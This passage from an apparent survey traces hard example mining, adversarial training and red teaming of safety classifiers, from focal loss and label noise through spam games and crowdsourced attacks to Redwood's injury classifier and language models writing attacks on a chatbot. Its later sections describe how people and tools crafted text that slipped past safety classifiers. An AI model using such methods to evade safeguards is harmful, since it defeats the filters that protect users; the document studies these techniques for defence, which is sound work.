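A photograph might have 100,000 easy locations at $p_t = 0.99$ and 100 hard ones at $p_t = 0.1$. Under cross-entropy, the easy locations have a total loss of 1,005 and the hard ones 230, so most of the loss comes from locations the network already classifies well. Under focal loss, the total is 0.1 for the easy locations and 187 for the hard ones.

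Focal loss raised average precision on COCO to 34.0%, from 31.1% with cross-entropy weighted to balance the two classes. Raising $\gamma$ to 5 put too much emphasis on hard examples and lowered the result to 32.2%. With a larger network, focal loss reached 36.0%, while the best of nine versions of online hard example mining reached 32.8%.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that training on selected hard regions worked better than training on many regions, while Lin and colleagues later found that training on every location worked better than selecting hard ones. The two results are compatible. Shrivastava and colleagues compared mining with a method that weighted every region equally, and their detector had already discarded most of the easy background. Lin and colleagues kept the easy locations but gave them very little weight, so those locations could still affect training if the network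 began to misclassify them.

### What selection does to the scores

These experiments measured how well detectors rank their candidates. A safety classifier's developer may also want to treat the score as a probability, for example to decide whether a person should review a message. Both the loss and the selection of examples can make the score inaccurate as a probability.

*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that a model minimising focal loss can give scores above or below the true probabilities. For $\gamma = 2$, minimising the loss would give a score of about 0.69 to an input that is positive 90% of the time. An input that is positive once in a thousand times would get about 0.07, which is about 70 times too high.

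Selection distorts scores even under ordinary cross-entropy. In the simplest case the training set has a different share of harmful messages from real traffic, but the harmful messages are typical harmful messages and the harmless ones typical harmless ones. A constant can then correct the scores. Write $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the log-odds, and let $\pi_{\text{train}}$ and $\pi_{\text{use}}$ be the shares of harmful messages in training and in use. By Bayes' rule,

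$$\text{logit}\,p_{\text{use}}(x) = \text{logit}\,p_{\text{train}}(x) + \text{logit}\,\pi_{\text{use}} - \text{logit}\,\pi_{\text{train}}$$

If a classifier is trained on data that is half harmful and used where 0.1% of messages are harmful, the correction divides the odds of harm by 999. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in training but 9 to 999 in use, so the message has only about a 0.9% chance of being harmful. A message would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being harmful.

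Mining also changes which messages represent each class. Let $s_1(x)$ be the probability that a harmful message $x$ enters the training set and $s_0(x)$ the same probability for a harmless one. Then

$$\text{logit}\,p_{\text{train}}(x) = \text{logit}\,p_{\text{use}}(x) + \log\frac{s_1(x)}{s_0(x)}$$

If selection depends only on the class, the last term is the same for every message, so the constant correction works. In mining, $s_0(x)$ is high for harmless messages that look harmful and low for other harmless messages, so the term varies between messages.

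In a hypothetical set of a million messages, 1,000 are harmful and some contain alarming words. A developer keeps every harmful message, every harmless message with alarming words, and one in a thousand of the other harmless messages.

| | Alarming words | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 500 | 500 |
| Harmless messages | 9,500 | 989,500 |
| Harmless messages kept for training | 9,500 | about 990 |
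| Share harmful in real traffic | 5% | 0.05% |
| Share harmful in the training set | 5% | 34% |
| Training share after the constant correction | 0.06% | 0.5% |

In real traffic, a message with alarming words is 99 times as likely to be harmful as one without them, but in the training set it is less likely to be harmful. The constant correction lowers both estimates but leaves them in the wrong order. Setting the threshold on real traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues did, controls how many messages the classifier blocks but also leaves the order wrong. The damage depends on how much the classifier can learn from the rest of the message. If it could perfectly separate harmful from harmless messages, both among those with alarming words and among those without, the share of harmful messages in each group would not matter.

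One remedy is to weight each training example by $1/s(x)$, so that examples the selection under-represents count for more. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that this removes the bias in the estimated error if the weights are right, but also adds variance. In the invented example, each of the 990 ordinary harmless messages would have a weight of 1,000, so one odd or mislabelled message among them would count as 1,000 messages.

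Weighting cannot correct for examples where $s(x)$ is zero, because they are never sampled. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) therefore requires every possible negative to have a sampling probability above zero. A loop that collects only mistakes breaks this rule because it never selects negatives that the model classifies correctly.

Statisticians have a gentler form of mining that keeps the rule. *Surprise sampling* (2020) describes a design by Fithian and Hastie in which an example's chance of selection depends on its label, its features and a rough initial model. Suppose the probability of selecting an example equals the gap between its label (0 or 1) and the rough model's score $\tilde p(x)$. A harmless message with a score of 0.9 then has a 90% chance of selection, and one with a score of 0.001 has a 0.1% chance. Here $s_1(x) = 1 - \tilde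 p(x)$ and $s_0(x) = \tilde p(x)$, so adding the rough model's log-odds to the new model's log-odds corrects the skew exactly. The sample still consists mostly of surprising examples, but the developer knows each one's chance of selection.

Correcting the skew during training is not always worthwhile. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) confirms that a model trained on actively chosen data optimises the wrong objective, and offers weights that remove the bias. It also finds that the bias can help large neural networks trained on relatively little data, because it acts as regularisation, which limits overfitting. A developer can therefore reasonably train on mined data without weights and use a separate random sample of real traffic to correct the scores and measure the errors. The random selection that Markov and colleagues sent to their annotators could serve this purpose.

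### When the hardest examples are the wrong ones

If hard examples teach the most, it might seem best to train on the very hardest. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, found that this could ruin training early on. Their network recognises people by turning each photograph of a face into a point, so that photographs of the same person lie close together. It learns from triplets: an anchor photograph $a$, a positive $p$ of the same person and a negative $n$ of someone else. With $d$ for the squared distance between two points, the loss for one triplet is

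$$\max\big(0,\ d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \alpha\big)$$

and the network tries to put the negative farther away than the positive by a margin of $\alpha = 0.2$.

Suppose the positive is at a squared distance of 0.6 from the anchor, and three possible negatives are at 0.5, 0.7 and 1.1. Their losses are 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The network learns nothing from the third. The first is the hardest, but if training uses only negatives like it, the network can lower its loss by mapping every face to the same point. All distances are then zero, and each triplet has a loss of exactly 0.2 instead of 0.3. Schroff and colleagues report that choosing the hardest negatives could lead to this kind of collapse.

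They chose what they call semi-hard negatives instead, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still inside the margin:

$$d(a,p) < d(a,n) < d(a,p) + \alpha$$

The negative at 0.7 qualifies. Its loss is 0.1, so collapsing to a single point would make it worse.

Schroff and colleagues also searched for hard examples within batches of about 1,800 faces, rather than across their whole collection of 100 to 200 million. Searching the whole collection for the hardest examples would have been impractical, and they expected mislabelled and badly photographed faces to dominate the results.

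Simple arithmetic supports that expectation. Consider 10,000 examples, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of them, and labels that are wrong on 2%, with the two kinds of error independent and only two classes. The classifier and the label disagree in two situations:

- The classifier is wrong and the label is right, for 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.98 = 98 examples.
- The classifier is right and the label is wrong, for 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 198 examples.

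Only 2% of all labels are bad, but they account for 198 of the 296 apparent mistakes, or 67%. That is more than twice the 30% limit that Markov and colleagues set for relabelling.

With a classifier error rate $e$ and a label error rate $\ell$, the share of bad labels among the disagreements is

$$\frac{\ell(1-e)}{\ell(1-e) + e(1-\ell)}$$

If a classifier is wrong on 10% of examples, bad labels would account for 16% of its disagreements with the annotators, rising to 95% if it is wrong on only 0.1%. Mining is therefore most dangerous late in the process, when the classifier is already good and most of its apparent mistakes are annotation errors.

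In practice, people and classifiers often find the same examples confusing. If the labels were also wrong on 60 of the classifier's 100 errors, the classifier and the labels would agree on those 60, and reviewing disagreements would miss them. Of the 180 disagreements left, 140 would be bad labels, so the share of disagreements that are bad labels would rise to 78%.

Sung and Poggio largely avoided this problem by mining photographs without faces. Labels for safety classifiers are less certain because the judges who assign them also make errors.

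The training methods described above then give bad labels extra influence. If an example is mislabelled and the classifier confidently predicts its true class, the cache algorithm counts it as hard and keeps it, and online hard example mining ranks it near the top of the batch. Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which limits the influence of outliers. When a classifier gives a score of 0.99 to the true class of a mislabelled example, the cross-entropy loss is about 460 times what it would be with the correct label. Under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, it is about 4.5 million times.

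### Relevant passages with negative labels

Text retrieval offers some of the clearest evidence of this problem. A retriever receives a question and searches millions of passages for those that answer it. Developers train it on questions with a known relevant passage and some negatives, and they usually take the hard negatives from the top of the retriever's own results. But annotators can read only a few passages per question. In MS MARCO, a widely used collection of 8.8 million passages, an average of 1.1 passages per question are marked relevant. Training treats all the others as irrelevant, including good answers that nobody has read. Retrieval researchers call these unread answers false negatives, but "unlabelled positives" is clearer because the errors are in the labels, not in the classifier's predictions.

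Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, read the top unlabelled passages for 100 questions and judged about 70% of them relevant or highly relevant. Training with such passages as hard negatives lowered the retriever's mean reciprocal rank to 26.03, from 33.32 without mined negatives. Each question scores 1 if its first relevant passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on down to tenth place, and the reported figure is the average multiplied by 100.

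Qu and colleagues cleaned the negatives with a second model that reads the question and the passage together. This model is more accurate than the retriever, which encodes the two separately, but too slow to run over millions of passages. They kept a top-ranked passage as a negative only if the second model gave it a relevance score below 0.1. The retriever scored 36.38 with these cleaned negatives, so hard negatives helped, but only after most of the wrong labels were removed.

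*Condenser* (2021), which introduced a different way to pre-train retrievers, reports that mined hard negatives improved both its own retriever and an ordinary one without any cleaning. The improvement in the ordinary retriever contradicts Qu and colleagues' result. *Condenser* suggests that its retriever had found better negatives. The damage from wrong labels may therefore depend on which model mines the negatives.

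More recent work uses language models to check the labels. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, to look for relevant passages among the hard negatives in six training collections, then had the stronger GPT-4o check the examples it flagged. In MS MARCO, they counted at least one unlabelled positive in 326,301 of 485,823 training examples, or 67%, although their text gives the figure as up to 56%. The share was about 3% in a collection of scientific papers.

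They tried three ways of handling the passages they found and tested the resulting retrievers on the benchmarks BEIR and AIR-Bench. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a retriever places relevant passages near the top of its first ten results.

| Treatment of unlabelled positives | BEIR, all 16 test sets | BEIR, 7 sets unlike the training data | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
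| Leave them as negatives | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.368 |
| Remove the whole training example | 0.506 | 0.423 | 0.364 |
| Remove only the passage | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.374 |
| Relabel the passage as relevant | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.386 |

Relabelling worked best, and it helped most on data unlike the training data. Removing only the wrong negatives helped much less. For a larger retriever, removing them lowered the BEIR score from 0.504 to 0.502, while relabelling raised it to 0.518. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra positives found by the search. Discarding whole examples made results slightly worse, probably because it also threw away good labels.

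The retrievers improved even though the new labels were far from perfect. Thakur and colleagues had people judge 670 of the question and passage pairs, and measured their agreement with the models using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.39 and GPT-4o-mini 0.32. One question asked which of two named magazines is about food, and GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines. In another case, the model's choice was better than the original label. The question asked when the main professional ice hockey league began, but the passage originally marked as correct gave the year for one of its teams.

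*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relabels some doubtful negatives and removes others from the training set. An openly available language model first tries to copy from each passage a piece of text that answers the question or helps to answer it. It then ranks these pieces by how directly they answer the question. A supposed negative that ranks above the known positive is relabelled as a positive. One that ranks below it but still contains part of an answer is removed, and only passages with no part of an answer remain as negatives. On BEIR, relabelling and removal together worked better than either alone.

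When such filters are cautious, they are most likely to remove passages that answer a slightly different question, which may be the most useful negatives for training a retriever. Some retrieval researchers use a compromise similar to Schroff and colleagues' semi-hard negatives. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes SimANS, which picks negatives ranked near the known positive, neither the hardest nor the easiest. Its developers found these negatives more informative and less likely to be unlabelled positives.

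## 2004 to 2022: people and algorithms that set out to fool a classifier

Spammers rewrite their messages once a filter starts to block them, whereas photographs of scenery do not change when a face detector improves. A spam filter trained on last month's errors may therefore receive different messages this month, partly because of its own success. From 2004, researchers began to include an adapting opponent in their training methods. Some simulated the opponent with a program, and others paid people to play the part.

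### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter used naive Bayes, which raises a message's score for each word that is more common in spam and lowers it for each word that is more common in legitimate mail. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, who gains something if the message gets through. The spammer's best plan is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and to make them only if they cost less than the gain.

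A filter that knows this plan can work backwards from the message it receives. If $A(x)$ is the message that the spammer sends in place of an original $x$, the probability that a piece of spam arrives as $x'$ is

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

A message that scores just below the threshold then becomes suspicious if a spammer could have made it cheaply from obvious spam.

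Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the filter that anticipated the spammer missed 164.

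These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows everything about the original filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied attackers who have to work out how the classifier behaves. The prepared filter also has to guess the spammer's method correctly.

Dalvi and colleagues then let both sides keep adapting, and the process never reached a stable state. With a spammer who could only add words, the filter's results alternated between two levels. The spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail, which makes those words common in spam, so the next filter stops counting them as evidence of legitimate mail. The spammer then switches to other words, the old ones disappear from spam, and the filter after that counts them as evidence again. Each new filter in this simulation was trained only on the latest round of messages,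 so its training data had no examples of tricks the spammer had dropped. Viola and Jones also discarded old examples, but their cascade kept its earlier stages.

### Training against the worst small change

In the 2010s, researchers found that they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. The usual defence was to create such pictures and train on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this adversarial training as a single problem:

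$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image with label $y$, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L$ is the loss, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), while the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even after that change (the outer minimum).

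Mądry and colleagues solved the inner problem approximately with projected gradient descent, which starts from a random permitted change and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has moved too far, the projection $\Pi$ brings it back into the permitted range. The network trains on the resulting image instead of the original.

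Adversarial training resembles online hard example mining, because the current network determines what it trains on at every step. But Shrivastava and colleagues chose hard regions from existing photographs, while Mądry and colleagues made hard examples by altering easy ones. The altered examples also need no new labels, because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network classified 99.2% of test images correctly, but a simple one-step attack reduced this to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried. CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, was much harder, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy under the strongest attack was only 45.8%. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy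 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, from 95.2% to 87.3%.

Network size also mattered. Small networks that could learn to classify ordinary digits gave every image the same label when trained against the strong attack. Separating the classes even after any permitted change to the images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the original images.

A low inner maximum guarantees that no permitted change will fool the network, but the search may not find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the losses clustered closely, which suggests that much worse changes are at least hard to find by following gradients. The guarantee also does not cover changes outside $S$, and on MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded the size used in training.

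### Two ways to overfit

The weights $\theta$ appear inside the maximum, so training can reduce the loss by weakening the attack, without making the network any better at classifying altered images. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this happens when the attack takes a single step. Training makes the loss curve sharply near each image, so the gradient there is a poor guide to where the loss is high. One large step along the gradient then raises the loss only a little, but an attack that takes several smaller steps still succeeds.

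Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure. When one-step attacks could make large changes to images, their networks overfitted to those attacks, did poorly on unaltered images and could not resist the multi-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues proposed training partly on attacks computed against other networks, which the network being trained cannot influence. Mądry and colleagues replied that an attacker with full access to the defended network could still break it reliably. A low error on the training attack is weak evidence of robustness, so a developer has to test with attacks not used in training.

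Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that even the multi-step method overfits to the training images. On CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% partway through training, soon after a scheduled cut in the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end, although the error on attacked training images kept falling. This surprised many researchers, because deep networks can often train for a long time on ordinary images without getting much worse on new ones. Creating new alterations at every step did not prevent overfitting, since the underlying images stayed the same.

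Stopping training at the best point matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate training methods proposed since Mądry and colleagues' work. Some of those gains may therefore have come from comparing a new method with a baseline that had trained for too long, much as the number of mining rounds had distorted comparisons between pedestrian detectors.

### People who write the attacks

In text, no edit is obviously too small to matter. A single added word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two sentences with no words in common can express the same insult. When a program altered a message, the old label might therefore no longer apply. In adversarial data collection, people write the attacks and also judge whether they are really harmful.

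Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, applied this to a classifier for offensive messages. Their baseline was a language model fine-tuned on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier would accept but would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger. After collecting 1,000 successful attacks, they retrained the classifier and asked workers to fool both the new version and the baseline. They did this for three rounds. They trained each new classifier on the attacks from every earlier round, which should prevent the forgetting seen in the spam game.

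The workers found the task harder each round. They could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries for each point, and their average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then 1.6. The share of their messages that got past the classifier fell from 74% in the first round to 18% in the third.

For comparison, Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. The table gives results for the offensive class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

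| Training data | Wikipedia comments: precision | Wikipedia comments: recall | Standard messages: precision | Standard messages: recall | Attacks: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 85.3% | 81.5% | 82.5% | 58.0% | 0 |
| Wikipedia and standard messages | 82.2% | 82.0% | 90.8% | 85.3% | 41.8% |
| Wikipedia and attacks | 71.4% | 86.1% | 77.0% | 91.7% | 67.6% |

The baseline scored zero because workers could submit only messages it had missed. Training on attacks clearly helped against attacks of the same kind. It also raised recall on the other two test sets but lowered precision. Judging by the figures, false alarms on the Wikipedia comments rose to about two and a half times the baseline's number.

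This is the reverse of Sung's result with hard negatives, because Dinan and colleagues added only hard positives. The harmless messages in their new training data came from ordinary small talk, and none was written to resemble an offensive message, so the new data did little to keep the classifier from flagging more. Part of the change may also be a shift in threshold, because they retuned the classifier's final output for its new task.

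The attacks differed from standard offensive messages in ways that reflected what the classifier could already catch. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the standard messages, 2.6% of the first-round attacks and 1.2% of the third-round attacks. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the standard messages and 9.8% of the third-round attacks. Attackers also relied more on figurative language and knowledge of the world. This is distribution skew again, but this time it came from people writing the examples rather than a program selecting them from a pool.

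Dinan and colleagues then collected 3,000 more attacks in which workers continued an existing conversation. The average score rose again, to 2.89. Workers no longer had to write something offensive on its own, because a harmless phrase can be cruel as a reply to certain questions. A classifier reached an F1 of 66.4% when it read the conversation and 59.0% when it read only the last message. The earlier rounds had made the classifier harder to fool with single messages but had done less to prepare it for attacks that depend on context.

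In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), Xu, Ju and colleagues asked crowdworkers to talk to chatbots and try to draw offensive replies from them. They collected 5,784 conversations containing almost 79,000 labelled messages from both the people and the bots. Using a classifier trained on these conversations to screen a chatbot's replies made it much harder to get offensive ones. This is closer to how safety classifiers are used now, because the attackers were trying to get a harmful answer, not just to get a message past a filter.

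*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) supplied the missing hard negatives. Over four rounds, trained annotators wrote about 40,000 entries, trying to fool a hate speech classifier with both harmless and hateful text. About 15,000 entries were variations on others, and many of these formed counterfactual pairs with the originals because they were edited just enough to change the label. Classifiers trained on the later rounds were harder to fool and did better on HateCheck, a separate test set that includes harmless statements resembling hate speech. Hateful entries made up 54% of the collection, so precision measured on it would be far higher than on real traffic.

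### Do such data help with anything except attacks?

A classifier trained on adversarial data can improve on adversarial test sets just because the same kind of writer produced both. To find out whether it also improves on other data, researchers need to train one classifier on adversarial data and another on the same amount of ordinary data, then test both on data from a different source. The most careful comparison comes from question answering.

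Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to groups. All the workers wrote five questions per passage and marked the answers in the text. The passages came from a shared set of 10,000 Wikipedia excerpts, each about 100 words long. One group earned a bonus for each question that the language model BERT answered wrongly, another tried to fool a different model, ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model involved. The study took seven months and produced more than 150,000 questions.

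They then built three training sets to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. If two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, the first set included those two. The second included two picked at random from the same five, and the third included two picked at random from the questions that the group with no model wrote about that passage. Each set had about 11,300 questions on the same passages. The table shows how often BERT gave exactly the right answer after training on each.

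| Training questions | Questions written to fool another model | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | Wikipedia questions (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 11.0% | 23.5% | 42.6% |
| Random choice from the same writers | 12.4% | 30.3% | 51.9% |
| Written with no model involved | 9.1% | 35.1% | 56.4% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions but worsened them on almost everything else. BERT did significantly better on nine of twelve outside datasets after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones. The main exception was DROP, where adversarial training often helped, but DROP's creators had also asked people to fool a model when they built it.

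Keeping only the successful attacks usually gave worse results than keeping a random selection of the same writers' attempts, even on adversarial tests. This counts against mining loops that keep only errors. The unsuccessful attempts seem to have added some ordinary variety that the successful ones lacked.

The skew is visible in the questions' opening words. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of those by ordinary writers began with "when", compared with 103 of those by writers trying to fool BERT and only 50 of those that did fool it. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus learned to ask about other things. The resulting training data contains few of the questions that people most naturally ask.

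Adding the adversarial questions to the original training data, rather than training on them alone, reduced the harm but did not remove it. Kaushik and colleagues suggest asking workers to edit existing questions instead of writing new ones, which would keep the topics closer to the original mix.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) argued that one to three rounds were too few to judge the method. Attackers may concentrate on a few weaknesses at first. If the developer keeps repairing the model, the attackers have to look elsewhere, and over many rounds their examples might cover most of the task.

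Wallace and colleagues used only ten paragraphs so that they could afford many rounds. Workers wrote sentences about each paragraph, and the model had to decide whether each sentence definitely followed from it. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that was retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds, and other workers checked the labels. For the final test, researchers wrote about 1,000 sentences on the same paragraphs without a model.

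For the first four rounds, training on ordinary data gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against a changing model was the most accurate, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained on data from workers who faced a fixed model scored between the two. People scored 93.2%.

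The sentences aimed at the changing model used a wider vocabulary, and their grammar became more complex from round to round. They also contained fewer of the accidental clues that let a model score well without learning the task. A classifier given only the sentences, without the paragraphs, could guess 69.7% of the labels in this group, compared with 75.4% in the group without a model.

Some of the advantage may be specific to the model that the workers attacked. When Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the same data, its accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary sentences and 85.8% with sentences written to fool the changing model. These still helped, but they reduced ALBERT's errors by about 16%, compared with 26% for the original model.

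The two studies seem to disagree because they mostly measured different things. Kaushik and colleagues ran one round and tested on outside datasets, while Wallace and colleagues ran twenty and tested on the paragraphs used in training. Their findings are much closer where their measurements overlap. In Wallace and colleagues' study, ordinary data also gave the best results in the early rounds, and all three final models did about as well on two outside test sets as the model they had started from. Kaushik and colleagues found harm on outside data, so neither study found a general benefit there.

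The density of the data probably matters as much as the number of rounds. Wallace and colleagues had roughly 700 examples for each paragraph, while Kaushik and colleagues' BERT training sets had about three for each passage. With 700 examples, even writers who avoid easy topics will eventually cover most of what a paragraph allows, but with three, what the model learns depends heavily on their preferences. This may also explain why attacks on the fixed model eventually became more useful for training than ordinary data in the longer study, even though that model was never updated to correct the weaknesses workers exploited. Wallace and colleagues also kept sentences that failed to fool the model, which usually gave better results in Kaushik and colleagues' study than keeping only the successes.

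A safety classifier for one narrow kind of request might resemble the ten-paragraph experiment, if its developer can collect hundreds of attacks on every variation. A classifier for all the messages sent to a public chatbot is closer to the test on outside datasets, so its developer has more reason to mix attacks with ordinary traffic. Wallace and colleagues hoped that their result would hold with far more paragraphs, but their study could not test this. Adversarial sentences took longer to write and check and cost about twice as much each, though they estimated that a small number of these sentences was still better value than many ordinary ones.

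### The injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to make failures extremely rare in systems where a single failure could be catastrophic. Their group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this on a harmless stand-in task. A language model received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character suffered a new physical injury.

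They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction, about 10% of them injurious. They then added attacks in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. They could submit one if they believed it was injurious and the classifier scored it below 0.05.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these attacks. After discarding paraphrases that the classifier caught and having people label the rest, the researchers had 12,514 more.
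3. Contractors produced 4,904 rewrites with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

For each new classifier, the researchers removed one original example for every example they added, so all the training sets were the same size.

Much of the classifier's reliability came from its strict threshold. Ziegler and colleagues looked for the lowest threshold that left the quality of the stories almost unchanged, as judged by people who compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones. They settled on values around 0.002, so the classifier would reject a sentence that it scored as 99.7% likely to be harmless. At that setting it rejected about a quarter of harmless examples. This hardly affected the stories because the language model could write another continuation. The result does not carry over to a classifier that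 blocks requests, because a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be useless.

The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious examples in a random sample of 100,033. With so few misses, the true miss rate could be between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so even a test this large could not show whether adversarial training had made ordinary failures rarer.

Ziegler and colleagues therefore also measured how long contractors needed to find a failure. The table gives averages in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

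| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time in both cases. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so the remaining failures were not new. The attacks also seemed milder, with injuries more often implied than described, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier.

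Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had made the classifier more robust to the kinds of attack it was trained on, without harming its performance on ordinary examples. Attackers still needed only about 26 minutes to find a failure. The team called the work exploratory and asked for stronger attacks and better ways to measure very low failure rates.

A few months later, Ziegler's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) called the tone of the group's original announcement too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures or eliminated blatant ones. Using the rewriting tool, a team member took about 40 minutes to construct a continuation with an unmistakable, violent death that the classifier scored at 0.10%, below the threshold.

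Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the attacks. If so, it could have become more likely to flag text that looked like a contractor's rewrite without getting any better at recognising injuries. The doubled times would still be real, but they would be weak evidence of how the classifier would handle attackers with other habits. The classifiers in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments had overfitted to their training attack in a different way, by making the gradient that attack relied on misleading, but the practical result is similar, in that the defence works best against the attack used in training.

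The reassessment also found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out rewrites as harmless, although about two thirds of them were injurious. It had 304 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and Ziegler thought it was not capable enough to learn much from about 6,000 attacks. Mądry and colleagues had found a similar limit in small image networks. The project's poor results are therefore weak evidence against adversarial training with larger models, and Ziegler did not think they showed that the method fails.

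Another problem was that the researchers told contractors to get the lowest possible score on a continuation that was still injurious. Contractors therefore wrote borderline cases, and the classifier got few examples of the blatant failures that mattered most. Many contractors also found a simple tactic and kept using it, because the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. Ziegler proposed collecting attacks in many small batches and retraining after each one, much as Wallace and colleagues had done with their ten paragraphs.

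Such a schedule would take human writers a lot of time. At 26 minutes each, 1,000 new attacks would take more than 430 hours, and the time per attack should rise as the classifier improves. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried and failed to fine-tune a language model to write the attacks, but other researchers were already finding ways to do it.

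## 2022 and 2023: language models begin to write the attacks

A language model can write attacks much faster than Redwood Research's contractors could. Most of its attacks will fail, but that matters little if another model can pick out the ones that succeed. Perez, Huang and colleagues tried this at DeepMind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the basic arrangement for red teaming with a trained attack generator.

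### Half a million questions for one chatbot

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Perez and colleagues also used Gopher as the attack generator, with different instructions. The generator wrote a question $x$, the chatbot gave a reply $y$, and a classifier estimated the probability $r(x,y)$ that the reply was offensive. The chatbot failed if this score was 0.5 or more.

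They produced the questions in four ways:

1. In zero-shot generation, the generator received only the heading of a list of questions and continued the list. Repeated sampling gave 500,000 different questions.
2. In few-shot generation, the list began with five of those questions. The chance of picking a question was proportional to $e^{10r}$, so one whose reply had scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one whose reply had scored 0.1.
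3. In supervised learning, they fine-tuned the generator on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.
4. In reinforcement learning, they trained the fine-tuned generator further, with a reward of $-\log(1-r(x,y))$ for each question.

The few-shot and supervised methods resemble the mining loop, but here the chatbot's failures improve the attack generator, and the chatbot stays the same.

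A generator trained only for reward would do best by repeating its single most effective question. To discourage this, Perez and colleagues minimised a combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\text{KL}(p, p_0)$$

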